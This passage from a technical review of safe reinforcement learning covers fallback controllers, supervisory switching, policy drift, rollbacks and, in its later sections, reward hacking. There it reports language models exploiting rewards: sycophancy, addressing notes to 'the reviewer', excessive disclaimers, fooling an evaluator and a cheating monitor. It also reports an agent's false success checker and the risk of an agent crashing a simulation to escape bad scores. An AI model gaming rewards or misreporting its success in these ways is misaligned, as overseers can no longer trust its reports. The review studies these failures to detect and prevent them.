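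Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, correct this by leaving the fallback's steps out of the sum:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\Bigl(\sum_{t\,:\,s_t \in \mathcal{R}} \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr)\, G\right],$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the region in which the policy is in control, and $G$ is the return of the whole episode, including the rescues. In the example, this gives the correct rates of 1 and 0. Importance weights, the usual correction for data from another policy, don't work here because most fallbacks always choose the same action in the same situation and so have no probability density to divide by.

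But the corrected gradient is right only for a robot that keeps its fallback. Without one, a long stride leads to a fall 90% of the time and earns −6.9 on average, compared with 2 for a short stride. The return would then change with $p$ at a rate of −8.9 instead of +1. The corrected algorithm teaches the robot to take long strides and rely on the fallback.

### What SafeExplorer achieved

SafeExplorer adds three things to the corrected gradient. The region in which the policy has control starts small and grows during training. The critic uses the actual outcome of each rescue instead of an estimate. The policy also imitates the fallback's actions, but only from successful rescues.

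Daneshmand and colleagues compared SafeExplorer with plain PPO on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each. It matched or exceeded PPO's final reward. Its recovery policy also had to learn, which involved many falls.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Falls while training the recovery policy | Reduction, recovery training excluded | Reduction, recovery training included |
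|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 168 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 17,723 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 quadruped | 17,458 | 830 | 5,469 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is the fair comparison for an engineer who has to train a recovery policy on hardware for a single robot. If the recovery policy is trained in a simulator or shared across 40 training runs, most of the original advantage returns. The Ant robot fell 838 times with an algorithm that needs no recovery policy and instead tries to keep falls below a set limit. That is about as many falls as with SafeExplorer, excluding those from training the recovery policy, but the algorithm earned less than half of SafeExplorer's reward.

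The corrected gradient doesn't explain most of the success. Used alone, it gave the lowest reward of any variant on HalfCheetah. A version without the correction or the other additions earned competitive rewards on two of the robots, but fell 3 to 11 times as often as the full method. On Ant, whose recovery policy failed in 8.7% of takeovers, imitating successful rescues was decisive.

A poor fallback can also be worse than none. On another simulated walker, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery controller on states close to a fall before training a policy with it.

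The Ant policy kept its high reward when the recovery policy was switched off after training, but the Go1 policy did worse. The recovery policy was still controlling Go1 for about 5% of steps at the end of training, so Go1 still depended on it.

### Learning when to help and when to stop

A fixed rule for returning control can't adjust as the policy improves. Interventions that prevent constant failure early in training may later deprive the policy of practice. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) handles this for linear systems by using the learned controller only once it has enough data about the current operating mode.

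In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a second learner chooses between a robot arm's learned policy and two kinds of automated help, one that steers the arm back to a demonstrated path and one that follows a scripted plan. It estimates the future reward of each option, as a critic does for single actions, and receives a small penalty for calling for help. It uses the same estimates to decide when to start help, which kind to use and when to stop.

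Such a scheduler can get stuck if the policy fails at first, because it stops choosing the policy and then gets no data on whether the policy has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore reserves regular periods in which the policy runs unaided. The policy passes if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. Several passes in a row lengthen the next period, and straying or a safety stop shortens it.

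On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, the trained policies succeeded in 89.7% of tests, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier methods. Training took between 29 and 131 minutes per task. A person controlled the arm for only 0.77% of the training steps, but people and scripted help together controlled it for 56%, so the method mostly replaced human help with scripted help. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from 0 to 88%.

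A scheduler that chose at random with fixed probabilities reached 75% success on the ring task and 80% on towel folding, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned scheduler. With 60 tests per task, the 5-point difference on towel folding could easily be chance. Without the scripted plan, success fell to zero on both tasks, so the quality of the help mattered more than its timing. Every version with a scheduler kept the unaided periods, so the experiments do not show how much those periods contributed.

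A person stood ready to stop the arm whenever it ran unaided. Engineers testing a walking robot could instead leave its safety monitor on and count every takeover as a failed test.

### Should interventions cost the learner reward?

In the load balancer described earlier, the learner received a penalty whenever the fallback was active. The two-step example shows why a penalty can be necessary. A long stride followed by a rescue earns 3 points and a short stride earns 2, so without a penalty the robot will end up needing a rescue every time. Any penalty above 1 point prevents this, but it also stops the robot from taking long strides at all, even though it might have learned to recover from them.

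*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the reward needs no safety penalty under ideal conditions. The paper's safety filter replaces an action only if it would take the robot to a state from which nothing could guarantee its safety. If the same filter stays on during training and use, ordinary reinforcement learning can reach the best return that any safe policy could achieve. A penalty could then only make the policy avoid useful actions near the edge of the safe region. *FAITH* (2026) follows this approach and puts no safety term in the task reward. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), policies trained with an active filter learned to avoid unnecessary overrides because the overrides interfered with the task.

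Fallbacks are rarely unobtrusive in practice. A recovery controller that stands the robot upright takes over for many steps and interrupts the task, which is already a kind of penalty. SafeExplorer gives no reward during a rescue and discounts the rewards that follow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-step rescue reduces the value of later rewards by 18%, and a typical Ant rescue of 159 steps reduces it by 80%.

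Experiments give some support to penalising unsafe commands explicitly. In a simulated pendulum task, Phan and colleagues penalised the learner's own unsafe commands, and the trained controllers gave no unrecoverable command in 1,000 test runs. Controllers trained only on the safe replacement commands gave one in every run, usually within about 15 steps, because nothing in their training discouraged the unsafe commands. Cao and colleagues' student did learn from replacement actions, but it had trained in simulation first and added its commands to those of a fixed model-based controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), a follow-up to Neural Simplex, penalises the command that caused the takeover and then also records the fallback's actions as training data, which removes the need for a simulator.

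Daneshmand and colleagues also varied the penalty on each step of a rescue, using a rule adapted from Yang and colleagues' work on a quadruped. On Go1, raising the penalty from 1 to 3 cut falls from 4,573 to 2,314 and raised the reward from 1,977 to 2,513. The larger penalty showed no sign of holding back useful exploration, although they did not try a value above 3. SafeExplorer, which has no explicit penalty, still had far fewer falls and more than twice the reward.

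A sensible penalty accounts for the harms and risks of an intervention that the reward leaves out, such as wear on the joints and the chance that the fallback fails. If the fallback in the two-step example failed as often as Ant's did, a long stride would average 2.04 points, hardly more than the short stride's 2. The learner would learn this from enough failed takeovers. But if the fallback fails only once in 1,000 takeovers, the learner may never encounter a failure, so the engineer has to include that risk in the reward.

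## Whether an old policy is still good after conditions change

In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) tested a robot arm whose policy had learned from more than 600,000 real grasps. The arm succeeded on 86% of attempts with a difficult set of objects. With the same policy, success fell to 76% when they made the gripper 1 centimetre longer and to 47% when they shifted it 10 centimetres sideways. No bad update caused these drops, and an earlier checkpoint would have had no reason to do better, because it had never used the altered gripper either.

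Further training on 800 grasps with the shifted gripper, mixed with the old data, raised success to 98%. Rolling back to the trusted original at that point would have lost about half of the successful grasps. But a newer policy can also be worse. With the longer gripper, policies trained on 25 to 800 new grasps scored from 51% to 93%. The one trained on the most data scored 69%, below the unchanged policy's 75% in the same comparison.

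As equipment wears, a controller that used to work well gradually becomes less suitable. *Fault-Tolerant Control of Degrading Systems with On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmed, Quiones-Grueiro and Biswas, 2020) simulates a cargo aircraft whose leftmost engine deteriorates, so that the fuel tanks on that side empty faster. Keeping all the valves between the tanks closed earned a high reward while the fault was small, but then did rapidly worse. At the highest level of wear, a controller that continued to relearn balanced the aircraft better than keeping the valves all closed or all open.

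A heavier load can make an old controller dangerous rather than just mediocre. *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants* (Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulated robot arm whose moment of inertia jumps between two values that differ by a factor of 200. Each of two controllers keeps the arm stable at only one of them.

Seasonal changes are different because the old conditions come back. Last winter's policy for a load balancer may do badly in July and well again in December. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, using simulated robots that lose a leg and get it back, with a change every million steps. Existing algorithms generally failed to retain old skills and respect safety limits at the same time. A stored checkpoint is useful here because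 it preserves the old policy, but something has to detect that the old conditions have returned. In these experiments, the researchers gave the algorithms the timing of each change.

### Telling drift from a bad update

When the return falls, an engineer can run the stored policy again under present conditions. This gives three numbers to compare: the stored policy's old score $A$, its new score $B$, and the current policy's score $C$. The total change splits into two parts:

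$$C - A = \underbrace{(B - A)}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{(C - B)}_{\text{updates}}.$$

The table works through three cases for the walking robot, with 20 episodes behind each score.

| Case | Stored policy then ($A$) | Stored policy now ($B$) | Current policy now ($C$) | Due to drift | Due to updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update | 100 | 99 | 86 | −1 | −13 |
| Worn ankle | 100 | 76 | 87 | −24 | +11 |
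| Both | 100 | 90 | 80 | −10 | −10 |

An alarm on the return would register almost the same fall in the first two cases, but they need opposite responses. Each difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points. In the first case, the current policy is 13 points worse than the stored one, or four standard errors, so a rollback makes sense. In the second, with the worn ankle, learning has already recovered 11 of the 24 points lost, and a rollback would undo that recovery. In the third, a rollback recovers only half the loss, and someone should also look for a fault in the robot.

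The decision to roll back depends only on $B$ and $C$. The old score helps find the cause, but it has to come from fresh episodes, not the ones used to select the checkpoint. Otherwise, the score will partly reflect luck, and the drop on retesting will look like drift.

The stored policy has to stay fixed during the test. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes real drift, where the best action in a given situation changes, from virtual drift, where only the observations change. A learner produces virtual drift by itself, because its new behaviour leads to new situations. Fixing the policy rules out this cause, so the robot's movements can also be used as evidence of changed conditions. *Detecting Model Drifts in Non-Stationary Environment Using Edit Operation Measures* (2025) notes that if nothing in the system is random and an unchanged policy starts reaching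 new states, the dynamics have probably changed. For random systems, it compares the sequences of states visited.

Testing both policies takes 40 episodes, or eight minutes of walking. The engineer should alternate between them. Suppose a draining battery lowers the score by another half point each episode. If the stored policy runs all its episodes first, the drain alone will make the current policy look 10 points worse. Alternating reduces the error to half a point.

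Other tasks need much longer tests. Distinguishing a grasp success rate of 76% from one of 86%, at three standard errors, takes about 270 grasps under each set of conditions. Julian and colleagues collected about 100 grasps an hour, so rerunning the stored policy for 270 grasps would take nearly three hours.

The test can also do damage. The longer gripper sat 1 centimetre closer to the work surface, so commands that were safe before could press it into the table. An engineer should inspect the machine first, keep the fallback controller active, and count each takeover as a failure. Stopping early also helps. Under the old conditions, a policy that finished 29 of 30 episodes would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance of falling in all of its first three, so if that happens now, there is little reason to run another 17.

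### Supervisory switching

Control engineers have long faced the same choice with conventional controllers. In supervisory switching, a program called the supervisor holds several controllers, each designed for different conditions, and chooses among them while the machine runs.

Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, describe how the supervisor decides. It has a model of the machine for each set of conditions, such as a light load or a heavy one. Every model predicts the machine's output, and the supervisor accumulates each model's prediction errors in a monitoring signal $\mu_p$. A small signal suggests that the model is close to the truth. The supervisor switches to the controller designed for the best model when

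$$(1+h)\,\min_p \mu_p(t) \le \mu_{\text{active}}(t),$$

where $\mu_{\text{active}}$ belongs to the controller in use and $h$ is the hysteresis constant. Suppose $h$ is 0.1 and the light-load controller is active. With signals of 20 for the light load and 19 for the heavy one, the left side is 20.9 and nothing happens. At 24 and 20, the left side is 22, and the supervisor switches.

The previous section described hysteresis as a gap between two tilt thresholds, but here the gap applies to the evidence. Hespanha and colleagues prefer this form of hysteresis to a fixed dwell time because a bad controller could do unacceptable harm before the dwell time ends.

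They also limit the number of switches. With $m$ controllers and suitably scaled signals that start above zero and never decrease, the number of switches between times $t_0$ and $t$ is at most

$$1 + m + \frac{m}{\ln(1+h)}\,\ln\frac{\mu_l(t)}{\min_p \mu_p(t_0)}$$

for any model $l$. If one of two models fits well enough that its signal grows only tenfold, there can be at most 51 switches with $h = 0.1$ and 14 with $h = 0.5$. Switching therefore stops for good if at least one model's signal stays bounded. With noise and disturbances, it may continue indefinitely, and the proof of stability then relies on switches being rare enough on average.

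Unlike the three-number test, this method never has to run the inactive controllers, so it avoids the risk of trying them. But it needs good models. According to the textbook *Adaptive Control*, a disturbance can also trigger an unwanted switch and poor control.

### Dropping a controller when data contradict it

If every model is wrong, the one with the smallest errors may be paired with a controller that makes the machine unstable. Stefanovic and Safonov (2008) formally explain this failure, which they call model-mismatch instability, in *Safe Adaptive Switching Control*. Their remedy uses unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and co-workers have developed since the 1990s and which needs no model of the machine. The supervisor treats each controller as a claim that the machine will behave acceptably under it, and drops the controller when recorded data contradict that claim.

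The data can count against a controller even if it wasn't in use. For each controller, the supervisor works out the command that would have produced exactly the recorded signals if that controller had been in charge. Suppose a simple controller sets the motor signal to $u = K(r - y)$, where $r$ is the commanded position, $y$ is the measured one and $K$ is the gain. The reconstructed command is then

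$$\tilde r = y + \frac{u}{K}.$$

Suppose the arm should be at 0 but has swung to $y = 10$, and the motor signal is $u = -20$. For a controller with a gain of 2, the reconstructed command is 0. A command of 0 would have produced a swing of 10, which is strong evidence against this controller. For a gain of 0.5, the reconstructed command is −30. The swing is smaller in magnitude than that command, so it is little evidence against this second controller.

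Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov (2005), in *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*, turn this into a cost. Leaving out terms that depend only on the controller's settings, it is

$$V(K,t) = \max_{\tau \le t}\; \frac{\lVert y\rVert_\tau^2 + \lVert u\rVert_\tau^2}{\lVert \tilde r_K\rVert_\tau^2 + \alpha},$$

where each double bar adds up a signal's squared size until time $\tau$, and $\alpha$ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Using only the single reading above and $\alpha = 1$, the cost is 500 for the first controller and about 0.55 for the second. The supervisor switches to the controller with the lowest cost when the active one's cost exceeds it by more than a margin $\varepsilon$.

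With a finite set of controllers, switching stops if three conditions hold:

- At least one controller in the set can stabilise the machine and meet the performance goals.
- No controller's cost ever decreases.
- The cost grows without limit whenever the data show that a controller is unstable.

The number of switches is then at most $N(V^* - V_0)/\varepsilon$, where $N$ is the number of controllers, $V^*$ is the highest cost the best controller could ever reach, and $V_0$ is the lowest cost at the start. With three controllers, $V^* = 10$, $V_0 = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit is 60 switches. Wang, Paul and colleagues report in *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* that, under such conditions, adding the supervisor can never make the system unstable.

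A poorly chosen cost can make a supervisor reject a controller that still works. In one simulation, Stefanovic and colleagues started with the only stabilising controller of three and used a cost based on recent tracking errors. The supervisor switched to a destabilising controller and stayed with it, despite the evidence in the data.

### When old evidence expires

The rule that costs never decrease can delay the return to a suitable controller after the machine changes. The light-load controller gets a very high cost while the arm carries a heavy load, and it keeps that cost after someone removes the load. The supervisor will return to it only after the heavy-load controller's cost has risen even higher. Battistelli and colleagues simulated the arm with its inertia changing every 500 seconds, and the swings under the standard method grew with each change.

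Their solution is to reset all costs to zero from time to time, but only when the machine's signals, relative to the commands it actually received, are not much larger than expected from the active controller's cost. This condition prevents the supervisor from discarding evidence of instability while it still matters. With resets, the costs no longer grew without limit, and the supervisor kept choosing the right controller as the load changed.

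Resets also helped when the machine stayed the same. In another simulation, a burst of noise made the supervisor drop the better of two controllers. The standard method never went back to it, but the version with resets soon did. Similarly, one unlucky evaluation can rule out a good checkpoint for the rest of a run.

The drawback is that the system may never stop switching controllers. Stability is guaranteed only if, at every moment, at least one controller in the set suits the machine, and if changes are either slow or far enough apart. The required gap between changes depends on the size of the disturbances, which engineers often don't know in advance.

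These proofs concern linear systems with one input and one output, and controllers whose commands can be reconstructed from the data. Such reconstruction is rarely possible for a neural network that reads dozens of sensors. For learned policies too, a checkpoint's score, good or bad, should expire when conditions change. At least one controller must also work, and this is the requirement most likely to fail. After a change of gripper, a library of 40 old checkpoints may contain none that can do the job, and switching among them would only try one bad policy after another.

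### When conditions follow a trend

If conditions change gradually, a policy's measured score may be out of date by the time the policy runs. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares forecasts of how policies will perform. Its method, SPIN, uses importance weights to estimate what each policy would have earned in every past episode, then fits a curve to those estimates and extends it into the future. To measure the uncertainty, it flips the signs of the curve's errors at random, refits the curve, and repeats this many times. A candidate replaces the safe policy only if the lower bound of its forecast is above the upper bound of the safe policy's forecast.

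Suppose the safe policy's return has fallen steadily from 100 to 90 over 100 episodes, while the candidate's estimated return has risen from 86 to 96. The safe policy averages 95 and the candidate 91, so a test that ignores the trend would keep the safe policy. The forecasts for 50 episodes from now are 85 for the safe policy and 101 for the candidate. If each bound lies 6 points from its forecast, the candidate's lower bound of 95 exceeds the safe policy's upper bound of 91, and the candidate passes.

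Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which the reward for each product follows a seasonal cycle. The table shows how often each method ended up with a policy worse than the safe one, against a target of at most 5%.

| Method | No drift | Slow drift | Medium drift | Fast drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no drift | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
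| Forecast with no safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no drift failed most often when drift was slow. Fast drift makes the estimates so variable that this test rarely accepts anything, whereas slow drift leaves them steady enough to look reliable. Ignoring slow drift may therefore be riskier than ignoring fast drift. SPIN slightly missed the target at the higher drift speeds. Its confidence intervals are exact only with unlimited data, and it reuses test data to save time. Without drift, it also improved on the safe policy less than the simpler test did.

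SPIN assumes that performance changes smoothly, which small changes in a machine's physics do not guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, a shift of 0.001 in the probabilities of what happens next could change the discounted return by up to 9.9 points from one episode to the next. Chandak and colleagues state that the assumption fails when a robot suffers damage or gets new sensors. They also assume that the policy's own actions do not cause the drift, which rules out a gait that wears down the robot's ankles. SPIN also relies on importance weights, so it has the trouble with long episodes described earlier.

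*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) describes a later method that allows for changes caused by the policy but has some of the weaknesses of the earlier two-stage forecast. According to the same paper, simply giving recent data more weight produces a large bias when the forecast reaches far ahead.

Two methods from 2026 forecast conditions and act before they arrive, though neither would predict a change such as a new gripper. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) treats a situation as unsafe if it will arrive faster than the learner can adapt to it. In a simulated driving task, this reduced violations mainly in short periods around each change. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts a vehicle's clearance from others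 at least ten steps ahead and keeps a pessimistic estimate of it above a margin. Its guarantees hold only if the forecasts' stated uncertainty is accurate and conditions stay constant within each episode.

### Restoring parts that fit together

An old policy can also fail because the software around it has changed. Suppose a grasping policy outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and the control software multiplies them by 10 centimetres. If a later version multiplies them by 20 centimetres, the restored policy's output of 0.5 moves the arm 10 centimetres instead of 5, even though its weights are the same ones that passed the test.

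In their October 2026 review, Luo and colleagues recommend restoring a compatible set of versions instead of a single checkpoint. The set includes the world model, the control software, the calibration and whatever the learner needs to resume training. It should also include the safety checks, because each monitor and gate was validated against particular policies and dynamics.

An old policy can require new calibration data, because calibration describes the hardware that is on the robot now. If a technician has replaced a joint since last month, restoring last month's joint offsets would introduce an error, so the engineer has to measure the new joint's offsets when restoring the old software.

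Luo and colleagues suggest saving each component with a record of its assumptions: its inputs, what its actions mean, the physical range it covers, the software it depends on, and the evidence that it worked. If the assumptions still hold, the engineer can reuse the component. If only an interface has changed, they can adapt it. If the evidence is uncertain, they can retest the affected part, and if a required effect is no longer possible, they should retire the component. A new gripper might invalidate a force limit but not the strategy of letting go, backing off and trying again. The review presents these as design proposals, and no benchmark yet compares them with reusing everything or relearning from scratch.

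### Damage that rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores only software, so a crushed object or a bent gripper stays damaged. Damage can also lead an engineer to misread the three-number test. Suppose a bad update makes the walking robot fall hard and bend its ankle. The stored policy now scores 80 instead of 100, so the loss looks like drift, even though the update caused it. The scores still show that a rollback will not restore the old performance, but to find the cause, the engineer needs a record of falls and impact forces from before the test.

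Damage can also corrupt the training data. Luo and colleagues describe a robot that crushes an object while exploring. Its reset routine then leaves the object out of reach, and a detector misses the damage, so the learner keeps the episode as useful experience.

Protection therefore has to be in place before the trial. If a new policy has a 1% chance of breaking the gripper on each attempt, the chance of a break is 18% over 20 attempts and 63% over 100. A rollback after the twentieth attempt avoids the later risk, but the gripper has already been exposed to the 18% risk. Luo and colleagues call for a limit on trials and a way to stop them before any update is admitted. A cap on gripping force, enforced outside the learned policy, would also reduce the risk of each attempt.

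## Rewards that rise while behaviour gets worse

Most of the alarms, gates and rollbacks described so far judge a policy by its return, which the learning algorithm also maximises. These checks work only if the reward is a fair measure of the task. If a policy can earn more reward by doing the task worse, the return rises and none of these alarms goes off. The update gate accepts the policy, and the system saves it as the new known-good checkpoint.

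### A faulty distance sensor

Suppose the walking robot now earns 20 points for every metre it walks, and a good policy covers 5 metres per episode. A sensor on the robot's torso measures the distance to the wall ahead, but it cuts out whenever the torso tips backwards quickly. If the robot sways 20 centimetres forwards and back, the software counts the forward movement and misses the backward one, so each sway adds 20 centimetres that the robot never walked.

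Random variation in the gait produces a few sways. They earn extra reward, so the learning algorithm makes them more frequent.

| Policy | Distance walked | Sways | Distance measured | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 m | 0 | 5.0 m | 100 |
| B | 4.5 m | 5 | 5.5 m | 110 |
| C | 3.0 m | 15 | 6.0 m | 120 |
| D | 1.5 m | 25 | 6.5 m | 130 |

The strict gate described earlier, which requires a 5.2-point lead over 20 episodes, would accept each of these updates about 94% of the time. Running more episodes would make acceptance more likely, because a larger sample averages out chance errors but not the sensor's error.

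Once D, the swaying policy, is the reference policy, the safeguards protect it. If a later update brings back proper walking, the return drops from 130 to 100, the CUSUM alarm goes off after about three episodes, and the rollback restores D.

After the sensor is repaired, D earns only 30 points and A still earns 100, but their stored scores are still 130 and 100, so a rollback would choose D. The engineer has to discard the old scores and run the checkpoints again. A system that keeps only its highest-scoring policy, as TD7 does, would no longer have A.

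### Noisy, broken and exploited rewards

A reward can be wrong in ways that call for different responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study language models that learn from another model's scores. They write each score as

$$\text{measured reward} = \text{true reward} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random error and $B$ is bias. Reward hacking means that training raises the average $B$ while the true reward stays level or falls. The same equation describes the robot's sensor.

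| Reward | Example | Effect on the return | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Readings scatter by a few centimetres | Varies more around the same mean | Run more episodes |
| Broken | A loose mount makes every distance read 10% short | Falls from 100 to 90 for the same walking | Repair the sensor and keep the policy |
| Exploited | Swaying counts as walking | Rises as the robot walks less | Repair the sensor and restore a policy that does not sway |

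Rerunning an old, frozen policy can reveal a broken reward, because the loose mount lowers that policy's return too. But this check can't reveal that another policy is exploiting the reward. Policy A never sways, so it still earns 100, and D's 130 looks like real progress.

Software has similar faults. According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model for programming, wrong settings on the test machines corrupted the verdicts on about 6% to 7% of samples and effectively flipped their rewards. If such flips were random, they would shrink the measured difference between two policies by about 13% without changing which looked better. But a fault that affects some kinds of program more than others will favour policies that avoid those kinds.

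A policy can also exploit a broken reward if its own behaviour can trigger the fault. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes agents that write and run code to complete tasks in simulated apps. Undetected faults in the simulation held scores near 47, and comparable training runs reached 73 to 74 after the engineers stabilised it. Their fixes included removing episodes with technical faults before scoring. However, an agent that can run any code could then avoid a bad score by crashing the simulation. The engineers tried to separate crashes caused by the agent from outside faults but knew of no exact way to do so.

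### What it costs to roll back after noisy rewards

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained language models to write programs that are both correct and fast. Because the reward depended on running time, a good program could receive a low reward if the computer was busy. When they timed unchanged programs again on the training machines, the programs' speed rankings against human-written ones moved by 41 percentage points on average. Switching to a separate timing service reduced the standard deviation between repeated rankings to about 2 points.

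Across 13 training runs of 10,000 steps each, the timing service still had four short periods in which it failed to give a usable result for more than a tenth of the programs. In the worst, which lasted about 80 steps, the average return was 0.02, compared with 0.34 for the run as a whole. An alarm on the return might well have triggered a rollback, even though the likely cause was the timing service and not the policy.

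Chambon and colleagues considered pausing training, discarding the affected data or rolling back, but did none of these. By the time someone diagnoses the problem, the policy may already have learned from the bad rewards. Discarding data wastes computing time, and restoring a run spread over many machines is complicated. They did not measure whether a rollback would have been worthwhile, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the computing time it would waste. The larger models trained on 256 graphics processors for about a day and a half. Undoing 80 steps would therefore waste about 17 minutes, or 74 processor-hours, and undoing 1,000 steps more than 900 processor-hours.

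Discarding only the affected programs also loses a lot of data. If each test has a 0.5% chance of returning no usable result and each program faces 80 tests, this rule would discard a third of the programs. It would discard programs that face many tests more often, which biases training towards problems with few tests.

Chambon and colleagues tried to keep doubtful measurements out of the reward. When the timing service failed repeatedly, the training machine ran the program itself, but a program that passed a speed test there still counted as having timed out. Otherwise, a program could have used so much memory that the timing service failed, then earned a fast time on the training machine. They also avoided a replay buffer because it would have mixed rewards measured under different conditions.

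Some faults may not show up as failures. Chambon and colleagues compared two runs with identical settings. Between steps 1,000 and 9,000, the run with almost no visible service failures had a mean return of −0.14, while the run with the worst bad spells averaged 0.34. They suspect that the service may have slowed down without reporting errors, but they could not rule out ordinary differences between runs.

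### A success checker that was wrong 91% of the time

Robots often learn from a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that write control programs for robots, test them and save what works for later tasks. In one experiment, the agents practised in a simulator without instructions or an outside judge, so they had to write their own success checkers.

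One agent calibrated its checker on 16 episodes. Only three were failures, and nothing moved in any of them, so a checker that only tested for movement could have classified all 16 correctly. The finished checker reported success in 699 later attempts and was wrong in 91% of them. Because the robot stopped as soon as the checker reported success, 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent also saved the checker's verdict in its memory as a fact, which was carried into every later session.

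This run succeeded on 4.6% of its final tests, while two runs with the same setup but without that checker scored 15.5% and 23.6%. The checker may not explain the whole gap, since identical runs in the study often had very different final scores. This was not reinforcement learning, because the language model's weights never changed, but a flawed check decided what the agent kept, as it would in an update gate.

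Having a person watch five randomly chosen "successes" would have exposed the problem, because the chance that all five were real was about 1 in 170,000. Rarer errors require a larger sample. If 5% of the successes a checker declares are false, a person has to watch 59 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false success.

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the checkers in simulated robot tests, describes two kinds of error. In a *phantom success*, the checker credits an attempt that did not fulfil the instruction, and in a *silent failure*, it fails to credit one that did. Phantom successes can happen because these tests end as soon as the checker reports success. For example, a robot told to stand a cup upright could get credit if the cup passes through the upright position as it topples. An update gate that uses such a checker can accept bad policies because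 of phantom successes and reject good ones because of silent failures.

### Two rollbacks of language models

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the sycophancy.

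Before release, automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for excessive agreement and decided to go ahead.

The user trial also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it partly measured the same user approval that the new reward had trained the model to earn. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

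The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. Choosing a checkpoint was easy because the previous version was available and had already served users. But the rollback also removed the update's other changes, which were meant to improve the model's memory and give it fresher data.

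According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company undid three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

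Anthropic restarted from a checkpoint saved before this behaviour began and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again. It does not report how much useful learning it lost in the three days.

### Measures the learner is not trained on

The engineer can't tell from the return whether the controller is exploiting the reward, so they need a second measure that the learning algorithm doesn't optimize. For the walking robot, this could be the distance it actually walks, recorded by an overhead camera.

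Wang, Hao and colleagues planted flaws in the reward used to train a language model. Each answer received a quality score, plus a bonus of 0.5 if it had a certain feature, such as self-praise. The model was trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the quality score separately. In six of eight setups, the total kept climbing while the quality score levelled off or fell. On a health test, one model scored 42.8 before training on medical questions, 47.4 after training without the self-praise bonus, and 36.1 after training with it.

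For the robot, the best check compares the sensor and camera distances from the same episode. The distance walked varies by about half a metre between episodes, but this variation affects both readings alike. If the readings normally differ by about 10 centimetres, policy B's one-metre gap is clear after a single episode. Comparing B's camera distances with A's would take about 20 episodes per policy to show the half-metre loss clearly.

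The second measure also has to be independent of the fault. A second distance sensor of the same type on the same torso would probably count the same sways.

Adding some trustworthy rewards to training can prevent reward hacking as well as reveal it. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a language model based on an evaluator's answers to questions about the model's solutions. After long training, the model learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions, and accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answers for 10% of the problems, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. An engineer who uses some camera measurements as rewards still has to keep other measurements out of training, because a learner can exploit flaws in the camera's measurements too.

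A monitor that detects cheating also stops being an independent check once it becomes part of the reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that some models trained with such a monitor ended up giving correct answers less than half as often as before training, which it classifies as hacking the monitor. It therefore judges methods by measuring performance with the original loophole closed.

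### Protected tests and audits

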